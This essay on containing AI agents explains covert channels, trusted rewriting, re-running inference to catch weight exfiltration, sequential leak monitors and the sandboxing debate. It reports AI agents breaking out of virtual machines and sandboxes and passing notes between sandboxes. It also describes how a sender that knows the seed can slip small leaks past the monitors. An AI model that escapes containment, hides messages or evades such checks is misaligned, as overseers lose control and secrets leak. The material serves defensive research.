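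Finally, the sender must be able to hide a message. OpenAI's October exercise showed that current models can use covert channels, at least with hints, so an operator shouldn't assume that a model is unable to. But Hopper and colleagues prove that a general method that learns about ordinary messages only from examples needs roughly 2ᵏ examples to hide k bits in one block of messages. Ten bits would take about a thousand examples and 30 bits about a billion. This limit applies to each block, so a sender with enough time can spread a secret over many blocks. It also doesn't apply to a sender that can calculate the probabilities of its messages directly, as a language model does for each token.

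### Fewer outputs and trusted rewriting

The most dependable defence is to give the sender fewer outputs to choose from, though this makes the agent less useful. A hidden message can't contain more information than the entropy of the output, whatever method the sender uses, so the operator doesn't have to detect the message.

If the agent has to write freely, a trusted party can rewrite its text before the text is sent. Postal censors did this during the Second World War. They crossed out strings of digits and sometimes deleted harmless-looking sentences at random in case they carried a message. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased, which suggests that the exact word had a hidden meaning.

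Hopper and colleagues work out how much rewriting is enough. If the warden may replace each message with a new one, drawn independently from ordinary communication, no hidden information survives. Neither does the useful content, if the message had any. In practice the rewriter can make only limited changes, such as those that preserve the meaning. Consider the rewritten message that could have come from the largest share of ordinary messages, and call that share δ. A hiding method that has to survive any rewriting of this strength can carry at most

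log₂ (1 / δ)

bits per message. Hopper and colleagues also show that a sender can get close to this limit.

Suppose the payroll agent's letters can express eight equally common decisions, such as an approval, a refusal or a request for a guarantor. Trusted code replaces each letter with the standard text for its decision. Each standard text corresponds to an eighth of the letters, so δ is 1/8 and each letter can carry at most 3 bits, whereas the original wording might have carried hundreds.

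A looser rewriter would leave more places to hide a message. If it changed the vocabulary but kept the order of the arguments, the choice of examples and the length, a sender could use any of those. It also can't freely rewrite a program, a price or a clause in a contract. Using a language model as the rewriter adds the cost of running a second model and the risk that it changes the meaning. The rewriter shouldn't be a copy of the suspect model, because a copy might recognise the hidden message and preserve it.

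### Running the model again

A defender can leave the text unchanged and check whether the sender had any choice in the wording. The software that serves a language model makes its random choices with a generator that starts from a number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, it should pick the same tokens again. If a trusted copy reproduces the reply, then the model, prompt and seed determined every word, and the server added nothing.

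*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for the case where an attacker has taken over a company's server and hides pieces of the model's weights in replies to customers. The method forces an attacker who wants to avoid detection to send much less data, though it isn't meant to stop every hidden message.

The match is never quite exact because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which slightly changes the rounding errors. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen. In the researchers' experiments, about 2% of tokens could change in this way. An attacker can hide information in those tokens because an honest server's output would sometimes differ from the trusted copy's there too.

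If each of those positions allows two tokens, the attacker gets roughly 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a reply of 500 tokens. With no check and a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, the same reply could carry up to 8,500 bits. The lower figure depends on favourable assumptions: the receiver doesn't know the seed, the attacker has limited computing time, and the uncertain positions occur independently. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find prompts that produce more uncertain positions.

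They also measured how much information an attacker could still send past their checks, using four open models and 500 prompts from real conversations. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the checks cut this to under 0.5% of what an attacker could send without them, while wrongly flagging less than 1% of legitimate tokens. If a company sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

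The same percentage is much less reassuring for small secrets. A two-kilobyte reply contains 16,000 bits, and 0.5% of that is 80 bits. Four replies could carry a 256-bit cryptographic key, and about 625 could carry the payroll company's whole salary table.

Checking a reply takes less compute than generating it. The trusted copy already has the finished reply, so it can process all the tokens at once, which typically uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently. The company can also check a random sample instead of every message. A terabyte a day is about 500 million two-kilobyte messages. If 1% of them carried stolen data, a 0.02% sample would include about 1,000 of those on average.

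To use the check, the company needs a trusted verification server and a tamper-evident log of every prompt, reply and seed. Nobody outside the check must be able to predict which messages it will sample. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no side channels, such as timing. The company therefore has to establish that the log contains every reply before it can learn anything about what those replies hide by re-running the prompts. The check detects a leak only afterwards, unless the company holds each reply until it passes.

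### Collecting weak evidence over many replies

A small leak may leave too little evidence in any one reply. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, built a monitor that combines evidence from many. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch wider than a chosen threshold, and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain such a mismatch, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. For honest traffic, the factor averages at most 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. The researchers average the scores for seven thresholds and allow for errors in estimating q, so the total probability of a false alarm is at most 1%.

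In their tests on four models, the monitor caught every simulated attack by a sender that couldn't see the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and never raised a false alarm. For comparison, they tested an alarm that went off at the first token the 2025 method classed as dangerous. That alarm missed all of these attacks and went off on every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this alarm rule and had left open how to combine results over time.

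A sender that knew the seed did better, because it could confine its changes to places where an honest server might also disagree. On one model, the monitor caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token every time, after a median of 85 replies. On another, it missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token throughout a 250-reply test. Honest replies from that second model averaged about 280 tokens, so the leak would total about 2,100 bits over the test, enough for eight cryptographic keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that such rates may be too slow for stealing the weights but can still leak small secrets.

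### When the suspect is the model

All of this defends against a dishonest server running an honest model. If the model itself is adversarial, the trusted copy is too. It makes the same choices again, so the reply passes the check. Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme offers no protection if the model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. The same is true if it reveals a salary from the prompt.

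The check is still useful because it limits where hidden information can come from. Apart from the small allowance for rounding, a reply that passes can depend only on the weights, the prompt and the seed. The noninterference theorem for LLMbda assumes that a provider's servers carry nothing from one conversation to another, and re-running lets an operator test that assumption if the provider cooperates. If the prompt contains one tenant's records, the reply can carry little about any other tenant unless the weights or the seed already held that information.

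A fixed seed also makes it easier to compare two runs that differ only in a secret, as Cohen's test requires, because random choices no longer obscure the result. Rounding can still obscure it.

### The argument over isolation

An operator who can't rule out hidden messages may try to isolate the model from anyone who could receive them, for example by running it in a virtual machine. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (September 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote of this approach, "It won't work," and quoted Trail of Bits, whose test found that GPT 5.6-Cyber often broke out. Trail of Bits attributed this to the amount of software an agent can attack, which even a virtual display increases. This is strong evidence against off-the-shelf virtual machines, but a smaller, purpose-built system would offer fewer targets.

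In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, weighs other people's arguments on that question. The incidents he recounts support both sides. OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package server, the only network exit they were allowed, which suggests that even one carefully chosen exit is dangerous. But OpenAI also rebuilt that server without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks, so a better-run sandbox might have held for longer.

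Green, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that email, Slack and shared documents could carry instructions between personal agents, much as OpenAI's package server did between agents in separate sandboxes. Isolating each agent from the internet is not enough if the agents can still communicate with one another.

Some in the industry now want to combine isolation with other controls. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for contained systems whose behaviour people can observe and whose limits they can test. Observing behaviour is the weaker part of that plan against hidden messages, and a limit on the number of permitted outputs is easier to test.

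*Side-channels*, an online essay, argues that people confuse keeping information from leaving a computer with keeping it from entering. Preventing information from leaving is very hard because everything the machine does affects its surroundings through sound, magnetic fields and timing. Preventing it from entering is much easier, because if a program computes a fixed mathematical function correctly, its result can depend only on its inputs. A program inside such a computation, however intelligent, can't discover facts about the outside world that its inputs don't reveal.

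The essay proposes withholding clocks, networks and sources of randomness, using memory that corrects its own errors, and selecting the training data carefully. A program that learns Go only by playing against itself comes close to this, but most language models don't, because they learn from huge collections of web text.

Several readers objected that real computers don't behave like pure mathematics. Rounding errors can reveal something about the processor, and attacks such as Spectre let programs inside a sandbox read data from outside it. The essay's author replied that those attacks need a clock or some other unpredictable feature, which the recipe removes. A reader countered that a hardware fault might serve as a crude clock. The author thought memory faults were too rare to matter, citing a rate of 0.2 to 20 per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3 took an estimated 1 to 3 million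 device-hours, so the expected number of faults is at most 0.06.

A harder objection is that exact repetition is difficult when a large model runs on many processors at once. The author believes that a laboratory could achieve it with some effort, much as blockchain programs already have to give the same result on every machine. The re-running experiments show that ordinary model servers don't yet repeat outputs exactly. In honest traffic, between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed from the trusted copy because of rounding, so the declared inputs didn't fully determine the output. Nothing suggests that these differences told the model anything useful, but they show that the essay's central condition doesn't hold by default.

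The argument seems right about which direction is easier to control, but it helps an agent's operator only with secrets that the agent doesn't need, such as other employees' salaries. A strict list of inputs would also have excluded the notes on OpenAI's package server, so no other agent would have received them. But the agent still has to know the tenant's salary and give the landlord an answer.
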